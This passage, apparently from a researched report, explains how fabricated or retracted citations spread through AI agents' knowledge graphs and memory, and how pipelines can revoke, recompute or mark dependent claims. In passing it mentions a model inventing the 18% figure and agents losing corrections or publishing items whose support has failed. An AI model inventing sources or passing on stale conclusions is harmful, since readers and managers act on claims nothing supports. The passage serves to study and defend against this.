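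The model wrote these labels itself, so Choudhary tested them by removing the withdrawn evidence and asking the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. For single, narrow claims that two names meant the same thing, the label was right in 68% of the clear cases. For summaries, it was right in only a third of the clear cases, and the errors nearly always kept material that should have been removed. There were only six such cases, but in ten further tests with 109 cases, 41% of the labels wrongly kept a summary.

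The errors came mainly from giving a whole summary one label. If one sentence still had a source, all the others could be kept with it. When the model labeled each sentence separately, its labels were right in every clear case after the retractions, and in 88% when Choudhary instead withdrew a type of relation. A pipeline should therefore record support for each claim rather than for each report.

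These retracted papers were real, so applying the results to invented papers is an inference. The search should work the same way, since it only follows links from a withdrawn item. The test of the labels is less reliable for fabrications, because it measures what the model would still write, not what the remaining sources support. Choudhary acknowledges that a model can fill a gap from memory. A model that invented the 18% figure once might do so again.

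### Conclusions stored in an agent's memory

The memory entry about 540 working days is easy to miss because it doesn't mention Hallworth and Iyer. If the employee tells the agent that Hallworth and Iyer's paper is fake, the agent may not find the entry by searching its memory for their names.

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in long simulated conversations. An agent checked items such as software libraries or research papers and remembered which had passed. Later, a user mentioned that something upstream had failed, such as a dataset behind a paper, without naming the items that depended on it. The agent then had to decide whether to publish those items.

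When its memory stored facts separately, the agent published 62% of the items that failed because of something they depended on. It still published 25% when both it and the memory software could see the whole store. When the agent reaches a verdict, the researchers' system, Tether, records what that verdict depends on. Before the agent reads a passing verdict, Tether follows those links and changes the verdict to "unsettled" if anything it depends on has failed. Tether reduced the share published to 0.3% and used 37% fewer checks than verifying every item each time.

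That result depends on when the links are recorded. When the conversation mentioned the dependencies in a different session from the verdicts, the share rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. The analyst's software should therefore save the link to Hallworth and Iyer when it saves the 540-day figure. The verdicts in these tests were true at first and became false later, whereas the invented paper never existed, but the software would follow the same kind of link in both cases.

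Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, describe a system that treats each kind of dependent record differently. It revokes conclusions and sets summaries aside for rebuilding. When an agent's action can be undone, the system records an obligation to undo it, which somebody still has to carry out. It logs other actions, such as a sent email, as irreversible. Li, Wang and colleagues also note that the system can't repair a dependency that nobody recorded.

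### Four ways to repair a dependent claim

| Choice | When it fits | Main drawback | Plant-wall example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the source | A source that somebody has read supports the same claim | A person looking for any source that fits may ignore contrary evidence | The wellbeing report cites only Marchetti and Dahl |
| Mark the claim as unsupported | The claim may be true and somebody is still looking for evidence | A later agent may leave out the warning | The 18% figure carries the label "no source found" |
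| Recompute the dependent steps | The method is sound but an input has changed | Rerunning a model may change unrelated text | 6% of 3,000 sick days gives 180 days instead of 540 |
| Withdraw the output | Its main conclusion has no other support, or nobody knows what else it affects | Sound material goes too, and copies remain | The company withdraws the budget report if the 540 days were its case for buying the walls |

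Replacing the source is best when the evidence was already in the graph, as in the wellbeing report. Even there, someone should reread the sentence, because "several studies" would now be wrong. Citing Marchetti and Dahl for the 18% would also be a mistake, since their study found 6%.

Recomputing works well for arithmetic, which ordinary code can repeat exactly, but less well for text. When Choudhary built a graph twice from the same 300 abstracts, the two versions differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed 6,248. A full rebuild would remove the bad sources, but comparing it with the old version wouldn't show which old claims had depended on them. The company should therefore rerun only the affected steps.

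Labeling a claim "unsupported" suits a draft better than a report that managers will act on. Agents often lose corrections written into text, as happened after some of Singh and Pawar's handoff checks, so the label should have its own data field, which ordinary code can copy. If a purchase or medical decision is imminent, withdrawal is safer while the company sorts out the rest.

### Whether corrections reach readers

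Nobody appears to have measured how often a correction reaches people who have read an AI agent's report. The record for published papers is discouraging, since publishers had acted on very few of the papers in the *Lancet* audit. Even a correction that reaches readers may not be enough. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) draws on research showing that misinformation can keep affecting people's reasoning after a correction, and distinguishes a claim's official status from its continuing influence.

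The company can at least keep a list of who received each report and send them a notice. The notice should quote the 540-day figure and give the new one, because "Hallworth and Iyer (2021) does not exist" would mean little to a manager who remembers only the figure. Agents that used the report need the same information in a form their software can match to stored claims.

The company should also keep the invented DOI on file, marked as fabricated, instead of erasing it. Some memory systems keep outdated entries for auditing but leave them out of ordinary searches, according to *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026). If the searcher later finds the citation at another company that copied it, the record will show that the DOI has already failed a check.
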